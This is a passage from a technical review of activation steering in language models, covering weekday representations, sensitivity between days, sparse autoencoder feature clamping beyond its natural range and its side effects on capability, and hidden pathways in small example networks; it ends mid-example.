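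They then computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. Its norm, which measures sensitivity, had seven minima, one at each day. These extended inwards and outwards as strips of low sensitivity, the spokes of the title. The table gives the ratio of sensitivity between days to sensitivity at days, so 1 means no difference.

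| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the centroids' span | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Jacobian norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large numbers are all in the first row, and they are the least surprising, because any network that treats the seven days differently and rounds to the nearest one will react strongly to movement along the ring halfway between two days. The third row is closer to what Heimersheim and Mendel measured, because a random direction has nothing to do with weekdays. In that row, the gaps are 9% more sensitive than the days in Llama and 25% more sensitive in Mistral, which fits the idea that activations in the gaps are unnatural in general. GPT-2 XL has small but real steps along the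 ring, though its gaps and days are equally sensitive in the third row, so it lacks this broader sign of unnatural activations.

The spokes also complicate the use of low sensitivity as a test for natural activations, because they extend past the ring, where an edited activation has a stronger weekday component than the average for any day. Gupta and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that inputs produce.

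### Whether the weekday words cause the pattern

English has seven weekday names, and each is a single token in all three models. A model that must choose between seven words will switch from one to the next at some point, even if it represents time smoothly. The steps might therefore come from the output vocabulary.

This is why the main experiment used sentences about missed trains. On the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, the seven weekday tokens receive about 74% of the next-token probability at the answer, compared with about 2% after "On Monday, she missed her train." The weekday tokens' scores still changed a lot as the edit moved around the ring, so Gupta and colleagues added further controls.

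In one test, they removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output by setting their scores to minus infinity. The change in the output distribution at each step became much smaller but still had seven peaks. In another, they tracked the score of each token in the vocabulary around the ring. The score for each weekday name changed fastest near that day, once per lap. The tokens whose scores sped up and slowed down seven times per lap were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' vectors were. Random sets of 14 tokens also showed the sevenfold pattern.

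These controls make it unlikely that the output words alone produce the steps, but they don't test whether the input words do. At layer 2, the activation at the word "Monday" has had very little processing and still depends heavily on the input token. Every input puts one of seven tokens there, so training has done little to make later layers handle a mixture. If this causes the steps, the experiment would show that the model has seven weekday words, but leave open whether it represents time between days at some later position, where no single token fixes the answer.

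### Clock time

The gaps between days would most obviously represent time within a day, and Engels and colleagues had found evidence for this. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane that best separated the days. The activations for early times shifted towards the previous day and those for late times towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

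Gupta and colleagues repeated this in Llama with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using 22 clock times on each of the seven days. Clock time had an orderly representation, but it was almost perpendicular to the weekday plane. The direction in which the activations varied most separated the hours and made an angle of 88 degrees with the plane. 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside the plane.

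The small remainder shifted in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were a weekly clock with each day's centroid at noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees from the centroid. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", shifted activations by amounts similar to the observed shift.

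A small shift could still matter if later layers read the time from it, so the researchers tested whether they do. They took 84 prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and used the probabilities the model gave to 625 ways of writing a time to calculate the average hour it predicted. Then they moved the weekday activation along the ring, up to halfway towards a neighbouring day.

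| Edit to the weekday activation, matched in size | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction | less than 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | −1.8 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | +1.1 hours |

On a weekly clock, moving halfway to the next day would shift the time by 12 hours, but the actual shift was just over a minute. For the last two rows, the researchers edited along the difference between activations for late and early times, after removing the part of it that lay along the ring. Those rows show that these prompts do respond to edits at the weekday, so the result is hard to explain unless the model keeps the hour somewhere other than the ring.

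This is the most convincing of the four tests because it compares the gap's predicted effect with its actual effect. It covers only Llama, so Mistral, where Engels and colleagues saw the shift, might still use it.

### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean "either Monday or Tuesday". To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the balance in five steps, from always one day to always the other. The five steps, 21 pairs of days, both orders and 32 endings gave 6,720 prompts. They read the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

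Activations mostly moved along the spokes as the balance between the two days changed. If the ring represented uncertainty, they would have moved around it from one day to the other. As the wording became more even, they moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days, and at an even balance they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was fully committed to one day. Their angle from the nearest spoke stayed at roughly a fifth of the angle between days. Once the wording favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of them were on that day's spoke and moved outwards as the preference grew.

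Averaging the activations would have hidden this. Suppose half of the prompts about Monday and Thursday produce an activation at Monday's point on the circle and half at Thursday's. Their mean lies near the circle's centre, where there are no activations, and could be mistaken for a representation of doubt. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately whenever the activations split. Centroid methods have the same weakness, because a centroid can lie in an empty region even when every activation used to compute it is natural.

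"Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" describes a varied timetable, not necessarily doubt about which day a flight leaves. But five other sets of prompts, which included "Perhaps Monday, perhaps Tuesday" and stated odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. The test was weakest for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly, and a weekday curve has to fill the gaps between those days.

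Wurgaft and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped weekday questions by how many days the model had to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The model was less certain of the answer when the number was larger. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles lined up along another dimension to make a curved tube. Steering around any of the first three circles still moved the output through the days in order, but the output was more spread out on each successive circle. Uncertainty again varied along a separate direction, not in the gaps between days.

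### Weekdays in ordinary text

Clock time and uncertainty are only two guesses about what the gaps might contain. The fourth test requires no such guess because it measures where weekday activations from ordinary text fall. The researchers took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third to locate the weekday plane at layer 28 and examined the other 32,799.

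Activations for the same day were scattered around their average with a typical distance (root mean square) of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. This scatter made the gaps between days look full, which could be mistaken for evidence of a continuous ring.

To find out where the scatter came from, Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of every excerpt, identical except for the final weekday. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that an excerpt, such as one about office hours, applies equally to all seven days, but it leaves any rotation, such as Monday moving towards Tuesday. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven clear clusters. If each day had moved independently, the subtraction would have reduced the scatter only to about 0.60. Context therefore mostly shifts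 the ring as a whole, with very little rotation.

However, the clusters have some width, so the sparse gaps between them may not be quite empty. If the clusters are round and bell-shaped, a scatter of 0.23 radii would put about 0.3% of activations past the midpoint towards a given neighbour.

The result also shows that researchers cannot tell from the plane alone whether a gap is occupied. An activation for "Monday" in one text can have the same two coordinates as the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday in another, but differ in the thousands of other numbers that record the context. A researcher who moves Monday halfway to Tuesday and leaves the context unchanged therefore needs to know whether a weekday ever falls at that midpoint in that context. The matched excerpts suggest that this happens very rarely.

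### Why early and late edits give different results

Wurgaft and colleagues found that probability passed smoothly from one day to the next as they steered along the curve, while Gupta and colleagues found that it changed in steps. Both results are valid because the two groups edited different things.

To see whether the prompts were responsible, Gupta and colleagues returned to the earlier questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", which can be edited in two places. The activation at "Monday" holds the starting day, which a researcher can recover perfectly at layer 2. The activation at the end of the question comes to hold the answer, but recovery there is no better than chance at layer 2 and doesn't exceed 80% until layer 18. Steering the starting day gave the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering the answer had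 no effect before layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

On these same questions, moving the starting day around its ring at layer 2 changed the output in steps, and moving the answer around its ring at layer 28 changed it smoothly. Sensitivity along the ring was 3.56 times as high between days as at the days, and sensitivity in a random perpendicular direction was 1.15 times as high. Both ratios are close to the earlier figures, so the wording of the prompts explains little of the disagreement.

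Layer and position are harder to separate, because the comparison changes both at once. Editing the answer at layer 2 does nothing, since the model hasn't worked it out yet, and editing the starting day at layer 28 comes too late to matter. The work on plateaus suggests that the number of remaining layers matters most, but these questions cannot confirm it.

Smooth output after a late edit is weak evidence of a continuous representation. Few layers remain after layer 28 to turn a gradual change into a jump. If Monday's score falls steadily while Tuesday's rises, probability will shift smoothly from Monday to Tuesday even if the model has never represented anything in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also averaged each path over 16 prompts, which would blur any jumps that occurred at different points for different prompts.

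Their correlation of 0.99 between distances along the weekday activation curve and distances along the behaviour curve doesn't show that the points between days mean anything either. To get enough pairs of points, they added four points between neighbouring days on both curves. They took these points from the two splines without running the network, so the correlation mostly compares one interpolation with another.

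Even if the output changes in steps after an early edit, the values between days may still have meaning. A network could represent a quantity continuously and then round it because the task needs a whole answer, as a thermostat turns a continuous temperature into on or off. In the one-number example, 0.2 is a valid value until the later layers move it to 1. Sensitivity measures what those later layers do with a value. The evidence that the values between days have no meaning of their own comes from the clock-time, uncertainty and natural-text tests. The sensitivity map shows that the network tends to replace those values with the nearest day.

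### What an empty gap proves

Some input might put a weekday activation in a gap even if no tested input does. If all 32,799 excerpts had missed the gaps, up to one in 11,000 similar excerpts could still reach them (at 95% confidence). Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so more than 10⁷⁶ different 15-token sequences could come before a weekday. Nobody has tried, for example, a large set of sentences about night shifts that start on Monday and end on Tuesday, or about calls between time zones where the date differs.

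*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce exactly. Prompts can be listed one by one, while activation space is continuous, so no prompt reaches nearly any of its points exactly. The unreachable points include nearly all those close to Monday, and very likely Monday's own centroid. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether the points between days mean anything, since exact reachability can't separate them from the days themselves. A more relevant test is whether some prompt comes close to a point, which the paper leaves for future work. It also notes that nobody can check all the prompts.

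The result may also depend on the choice of curve, since sensitivity between the days could be lower along another path. Gupta and colleagues tried different distances from the centre, but a path could also leave the ring in thousands of other directions. They reply that researchers steer along the spline in practice, so its flaws matter whatever their cause.

Steering can also succeed when the points between known values mean nothing. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ways of locating a concept by picking random points from the fitted shape, writing them into a model and checking whether the text that followed mentioned the concept. For the concepts of days and years, they picked points evenly along a spline, so nearly all of them fell between known values. Steering with the spline did about as well as the best methods they tested. But a model that rounds every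 point to the nearest day would also pass this check, because its text would still mention a day.

As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, separate states may also be unusually easy to find for weekdays because the concept has only seven values. In the earlier experiments on a car's position and on the average of a list of numbers, every intermediate value had inputs that corresponded to it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B through temperatures and colours by grouping prompts into five to ten ranges and moving in straight lines between the averages. A researcher can check those gaps in the same way, using a temperature that falls between two averages.

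Even then, the size of the gap between known values matters. "72" and "73" are separate tokens, so a model's curve from freezing to boiling could look smooth overall but consist of small plateaus at a finer scale. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

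## Pushing a feature past its observed range

A researcher who sets a feature above the highest value that any input produces has to extrapolate, because all the known values lie below that point. A point between Monday and Tuesday, by contrast, has a known value on each side. Most experiments that extrapolate this way increase a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, often to several times its natural maximum. This can greatly change what the model writes, but past some strength the model also gets worse at unrelated tasks.

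### Sparse autoencoders and clamping

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. An encoder first computes a strength for each feature i,

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

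and a decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and b are learned. Training penalises poor reconstructions and large strengths, and the penalty on strengths keeps most features at zero. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

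Clamping replaces one feature's strength z with a chosen number v, which changes the reconstruction by (v − z)d. Passing on the reconstruction alone would also discard whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and Grant and colleagues found that reconstructions differ from natural activations even when nobody clamps anything. Researchers can avoid this by adding the missing part, h − ĥ, back in. The edited activation is then

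h′ = h + (v − z)d.

If the feature was inactive, z is 0 and the edit is the same as linear steering with the vector vd.

The formula resembles the earlier one for setting a value, h + (c − w·h)w, but takes the current value from the encoder. The encoder uses its own vector e, adds a constant and cuts off anything below zero, so it may not read v after the edit. Suppose e·d = 1 and the encoder's sum before the cutoff is −3, so that z = 0. Clamping to 5 adds 5 to the sum, so the encoder then reads 2 instead of 5.

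The cutoff, called a ReLU, also means that no input can give a feature a negative strength, so any negative clamp is outside the feature's natural range. The autoencoder can't register the negative value. If a feature with strength 4 is clamped to −20 in the same example, the encoder outputs 0, as it does on any text unrelated to the feature.

If the negative number is small, the edited activation may still be ordinary, because other features and the part that the features don't capture also contribute to an activation's coordinate along d. If that coordinate varies between −2 and 2 on texts where the feature is off, moving it from 0 to −1 keeps it within that range, but moving it to −20 doesn't.

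### Ten times the maximum

One feature in Claude responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found a feature that responded to errors in computer code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug.

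Anthropic put the bridge version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature best when the feature is strongly active. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 texts that activated the feature. It fitted the strongest cases very well, but weaker ones included other landmarks and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by this rating, the typical text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and compares the label to naming water after drowning. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Even so, clamping the feature to ten times its maximum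 tests the label where it already fits best, and gives little evidence about the weak activations that make up most of the feature's ordinary activity.

How large "ten times the maximum" is also depends on which texts researchers search to find the maximum. In a later study, a biology feature reached 2.6 on general web text and 10.88 on a set of biology questions, so ten times the first maximum is only 2.4 times the second.

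Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how such edits affect Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on test questions. The researchers steered the model with each of 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. Accuracy on questions about medical research followed a similar pattern. The paper doesn't state the unit of strength, so its limit of 5 can't be compared directly with the bridge feature's setting of ten times its maximum.

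Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, show how an answer deteriorates as steering gets stronger. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a steering strength of 0, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it rambled about men in elementary school teaching and never completed the sentence.

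Steering had side effects even within the safe range. Raising that same feature from −5 to 5 increased a gender bias score by 10% and an age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion moved answers about immigration further than a feature about immigrants taking jobs did. Ordinary prompts had side effects too. When a prompt told the model what view of abortion to hold, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. Some of the spillover from steering may therefore reflect associations that the model makes without steering, rather than unnatural activations.

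### Forcing refusals

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer by turning up a feature linked to refusing requests. They found candidate features by recording which ones were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped the most effective one to 10 or 12 on every prompt.

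| Measure | No clamp | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| Exam questions correct (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| School maths problems correct (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The last increase in strength, from 10 to 12, did more harm than good. Correct refusals rose by about 5 percentage points, but scores fell by 23 points on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and by 34 points on the maths problems.

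O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to these benchmarks, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the others. A fixed preference for a letter could explain part of the drop on MMLU, but not the drop in maths, where the model has to work out a number.

Clamping a feature that made the model talk about philosophy did as much harm or more on some benchmarks, so the damage was not specific to refusal. The philosophy clamp also once led the model to credit the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern at a clamp of only 2.5, which raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60% to 80% and lowered maths accuracy from 79% to 61%. Clamp values are in each autoencoder's own units, so a value that suits one model doesn't indicate what will suit another.

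*Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compares a commercial steering tool with ordinary prompting, likewise reports that steered models struggle to keep their text coherent.

### Removing knowledge with negative strengths

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) pushed features below their observed range. They aimed to remove dangerous biology knowledge from two small Google Gemma models without removing anything else. They clamped each chosen feature only on tokens where it was already active, which limits the damage to other topics.

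They first studied the biology feature mentioned above on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The correct answer was A.

| Feature clamped to | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; A stays above 99% |
| −5 | very little |
| −10 to −15 | A starts to lose probability to C |
| −18 to −20 | C rises above 99% |
| beyond −20, down to −200 | little further change |

Clamping the feature to values down to about −20 hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary web text. Its predictions got worse beyond that, although the loss remained small in absolute terms. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions didn't fall until the clamp passed −30, but that check used only 97 questions, all of which the model had originally answered correctly regardless of the order of the options.

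The first row matters most for interpretation. Setting the feature to zero, a value it takes on ordinary inputs, had no effect. If the model needed this feature to answer the question, removing it should have made its answer worse. The model probably has the information elsewhere too, and the negative clamp worked by adding something new to the activation.

It's also unclear whether the model forgot anything. Forgetting should leave the model unsure, but it became almost certain of a wrong answer. Farrell and colleagues reordered the four options in all 24 ways and found that the clamped model was wrong in 19. A model that always picked the third option would be wrong in 18, and one that guessed randomly would be wrong in about 18, so the result is consistent with either.

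Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction of the push mattered. They pushed only when the biology features were active, but along the directions of randomly chosen features. In one of the Gemma models, this removed much less knowledge than pushing along the biology features' own directions. In the other, which had answered the bat question, random directions worked just as well, so a large push in almost any direction may be enough to disrupt that model's answers. A smaller test on the bat question suggested more strongly that the choice of feature matters, since pushing other features active on the same text either had no effect or caused more damage elsewhere.

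Clamping 10 to 50 features at once removed more knowledge, but it did more harm on unrelated questions than an existing method that removes the same amount by retraining the weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a revised version of the clamp keeps more of the safe knowledge than either method. Better targeting can evidently reduce the harm from a negative clamp, even though the clamp still sets a feature to a value that no input produces.

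### How a large push drowns out the rest

Part of the damage may come from normalisation. A transformer rescales each activation to a standard length before an attention or perceptron layer uses it, so making one component much larger makes all the others smaller in what that layer receives.

If an activation a and a feature direction d are perpendicular and both have length 1, adding d with strength s gives a + sd, which has length √(1 + s²). After normalisation, the component along d is s/√(1 + s²) and the component along a is 1/√(1 + s²). These are also the cosines of the angles that the edited activation makes with d and a.

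| Strength s | Cosine with feature | Cosine with original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Raising the feature's strength from 3 to 10 increases its share by only 5%, but it cuts everything else by more than two-thirds. The next layer therefore receives about the same amount of the concept as before, with most of the question, the context and the grammar removed.

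Later layers can't easily cancel a large push. They add their updates to the running sum, which still contains the full push. Because normalisation keeps their inputs at a standard length, their updates tend to be of ordinary size, which is small compared with the push.

The table gives strength relative to the length of the whole activation, but researchers usually report it as a multiple of the feature's maximum. If a feature's natural maximum is 5% of the activation's length, ten times the maximum is a strength of 0.5 and leaves the original mostly intact. If the maximum is 50% of the length, the same multiple is a strength of 5 and leaves a cosine of only 0.2 with the original. A small maximum relative to the activation could be one reason the bridge version of Claude still wrote fluent sentences at a multiple that sounds extreme. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply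 feature values by up to 15, which is also hard to interpret without knowing the activation's length.

### A formula for the decline

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed a general formula for how steering effects change with strength. They compared adding a vector to the activations with two ways of adjusting the weights, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The target behaviours included psychopathic and power-seeking answers.

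Each question has a pair of answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. Utility is log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds of P, where P is the sum of the two probabilities. A model that produces nonsense gives both answers a low probability, which lowers utility. Utility also falls when the model gives a sensible answer that is worded differently, so the measure is rather strict.

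As strength increased, preference first rose in a straight line, then bent and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined on both sides. Xu and colleagues explain this with two assumptions:

1. On inputs that the model handles well, its activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the activation manifold.
2. The remaining layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. Stronger steering moves activations further away on average, and this causes most of the loss of capability.

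They call the reliability "validity" and model it at strength m as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p).

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the surface, L sets how far it can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths each have their own m₀, L and p. The two measures are then

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′,

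where α is the effect of one unit of steering while validity is high, and the other letters are constants. Steering pushes preference up through αm and down through D(m), but it affects utility only through D(m).

For example, let m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, α = 1 and β = b = 0. At a strength of 1, validity and preference are both 0.80. At 2, validity falls to 0.50 and preference rises to 1.00. At 10, validity is 0.04 and preference is 0.38. Beyond 2, a higher strength makes the model show less of the target behaviour.

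The curves fitted the measurements closely, with most R² values above 0.95 and the lowest at 0.83. But the equation for preference has up to nine adjustable numbers, counting both signs of m, so it could fit many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues also fitted it to the model's outputs, so the value of m₀ comes from the shape of the output curve, not from a measurement of how far the activations were from natural ones.

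Normalisation alone can produce the same curve. In the example with perpendicular vectors, it multiplies every component by 1/√(1 + m²), which is exactly D(m) with m₀ = 0, L = 1 and p = ½. If a network did nothing after the edit except normalise the activation and take a dot product, its preference and utility would follow Xu and colleagues' equations perfectly. No activation in that network is invalid, since it treats them all alike. (If the vectors aren't perpendicular, only m₀, L and the constants change.)

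The fit therefore supports the formula as a description of how control and capability trade off, but it is little evidence that the manifold causes the trade-off. The fitted values of p could help separate the two explanations, because normalisation alone predicts p = ½ on both sides. Measuring the distance from natural activations directly could also help.

Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training method called SPLIT, which mostly outperformed the alternatives they tested. It rewards the model for a gap between the two answers and for keeping both probable. The objective doesn't refer to the manifold, so the method could work whichever explanation is right.

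### What "more than full" could mean

Even if a strong push did no damage, it might still be unclear what value it sets. A feature's strength can represent different things, and not all of them extend past the observed maximum.

The feature may measure the degree of a concept such as heat or loudness. A value above any in the data then still makes sense, and a researcher can often predict its effect. In the earlier experiment with lists of numbers, the model's estimate of the average ranged from 300 to 700. If a researcher extends the curve to 750, an ordinary list with that average shows what the model should do. The researcher could also try 1,500, although the model has single tokens only for numbers up to 999. With a standard deviation of 100, the earlier formula for the probability of each number predicts that 999 will be the most likely output and that probability will fall by a factor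 of about 2.7 for every 20 numbers below it. If the model's output had that shape, 1,500 would be a meaningful value for later layers even though no input of this kind had produced it.

A feature's strength may instead measure confidence that a concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues suggest as one reason why weak activations fit their labels less well. Confidence cannot exceed 100%. If a strength of 3 represents log-odds of 3, the concept is about 95% likely, and at a strength of 30 the probability is within one part in 10 trillion of 100%. There is little reason for a model to behave very differently at these two strengths, so a dramatic change in behaviour would suggest that the push was doing something other than raising confidence.

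Category membership also has a maximum, since an animal can't be more than fully a mammal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that language models represent the values of a category as the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Every point inside the simplex is a mixture of the corners, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

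Suppose mammal is (1, 0, 0), bird is (0, 1, 0) and fish is (0, 0, 1). A push from bird to mammal that continues for the same distance again arrives at (2, −1, 0). The same push starting from fish arrives at (2, 0, −1). These two versions of "twice a mammal" are as far apart as bird and fish are, so "twice a mammal" doesn't describe a single point. If a later layer chooses the largest number, both points will still produce "mammal", so the right answer from the model isn't evidence that the value had a meaning.

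*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., 2025) proposes a related picture for DINOv2, a model that processes images. It describes an activation as a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from its own group of prototypes. An image of a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of colours and a mixture of textures. The weights within each group again add up to 1, so the coordinate in any direction d has a maximum, which is the sum of the largest dot product with d from each group. If the largest dot products are 3 for animals, 1 for colours and 0 for textures, the coordinate cannot exceed 4. Clamping it to 10 would then move the activation out of the occupied region, whatever the image shows.

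A sparse autoencoder's decoder rules out negative feature strengths but sets no upper limit, so ten times the observed maximum is as valid as half of it. The prototype account also sets an upper limit. Researchers who rely on the autoencoder's formula may overlook that limit because the formula doesn't include it.

A feature's natural strengths hint at which description suits it. If they cluster just below the highest observed value, that value is probably a ceiling. A long, thinning tail suggests that a larger sample of text would reach higher values. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a rare topic can look like a long tail and a narrow sample can look like a ceiling.

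### Why researchers push hard anyway

A researcher who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests may not care whether a value has a meaning, only how often the model refuses and what else it gets wrong. O'Brien and colleagues measured both at the strengths they tried, and their measurements would be valid even if every edited activation were unnatural.

Strong pushes can also make a faint effect visible. At its natural strength, a feature may shift the next word's probability too little to notice in a few samples. Turning it up shows which words it promotes. The bridge experiment is good evidence that the feature's direction promotes text about the bridge when it is strong enough. Templeton and colleagues chose the label from the texts that activate the feature before they steered with it, and a feature picked at random from among millions would be unlikely to make a model talk about that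 bridge.

A large push can show that a feature controls a model's output, but it takes further evidence to show that the feature does the same job at ordinary strengths and so helps explain the model's reasoning. The push can also activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on real inputs. For a feature that responds to functions that add numbers, Templeton and colleagues also estimated how much each active feature contributed to an unedited answer, and this one ranked among the top ten. Unlike a clamp at ten times the maximum, that estimate is evidence about the model's normal behaviour.

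Testing a series of strengths can connect a feature's normal effect to the effect of a strong push, provided that the series starts inside the natural range. If the effect appears there and grows steadily, the strong push has probably magnified something the feature normally does. The biology feature failed this test on the bat question. Its natural strengths ran from 0 to about 11, but removing it entirely changed nothing, and the answer began to change only when the feature was clamped well below any strength that an input could produce.

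## Writing to directions that no input uses

An edit can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that has no role in producing that answer on real inputs. In the AND network with an unused third number, the researcher did this on purpose by writing to that number. It can also happen by accident, when an edit that looks sensible moves the activation in a direction that no input does. Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or circuit a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural activations but becomes active and affects the output under an intervention.

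### A decision carried by a silent unit

Grant and colleagues give a small network in which a common edit has this effect. The edit adds the difference between the average activations of two classes, which is also a standard way to make a steering vector. The network starts from an activation of four numbers and computes three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

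u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The answer is class A if the score u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above 0 and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. Subtracting the B average from the A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B activation should change the answer to A.

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Answer |
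|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Midpoint of the two A activations: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

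Both edits give the expected answer, but in case 1 the whole score comes from u₃, which is 0 on all four natural activations. The edit activates u₃ by setting h₄ to −0.5, a value that no input produces. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the edit had made the network recognise class A in its usual way.

In case 2 the score comes from u₁, which has exactly the value it has on a natural class-A activation. But this edit also depends on an unnatural value, because class-A activations always have h₄ = 0. If we set h₄ to 0 here, u₁ falls to 0 and the answer goes back to B.

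The last row of the table complicates Grant and colleagues' argument that the edit worked only by leaving the natural activations. As confirmation, they moved the edited activation to the nearest point on the line between the two class-A activations, which made unit u₃ inactive and returned the answer to B. But that point is the midpoint, which the network assigns to class B anyway. The case 2 edit has the same nearest point, and moving it there also changes its answer to B, although that edit did not rely on u₃. Every other point on the line scores above 0. The table's u₃ column is therefore better evidence of a hidden pathway than the projection is. The midpoint also shows that the network can assign a point between two natural members of one class to another class.

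Swaps can also activate u₃. Copying h₁ from the first class-A activation into the second gives (1, 1, 1, 0), where u₃ is 1.

### A side effect that appears only in some contexts

Grant and colleagues then extend the network to three classes and add a number v that stands for the context, meaning information from elsewhere in the input. The scores are now

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + v − 1

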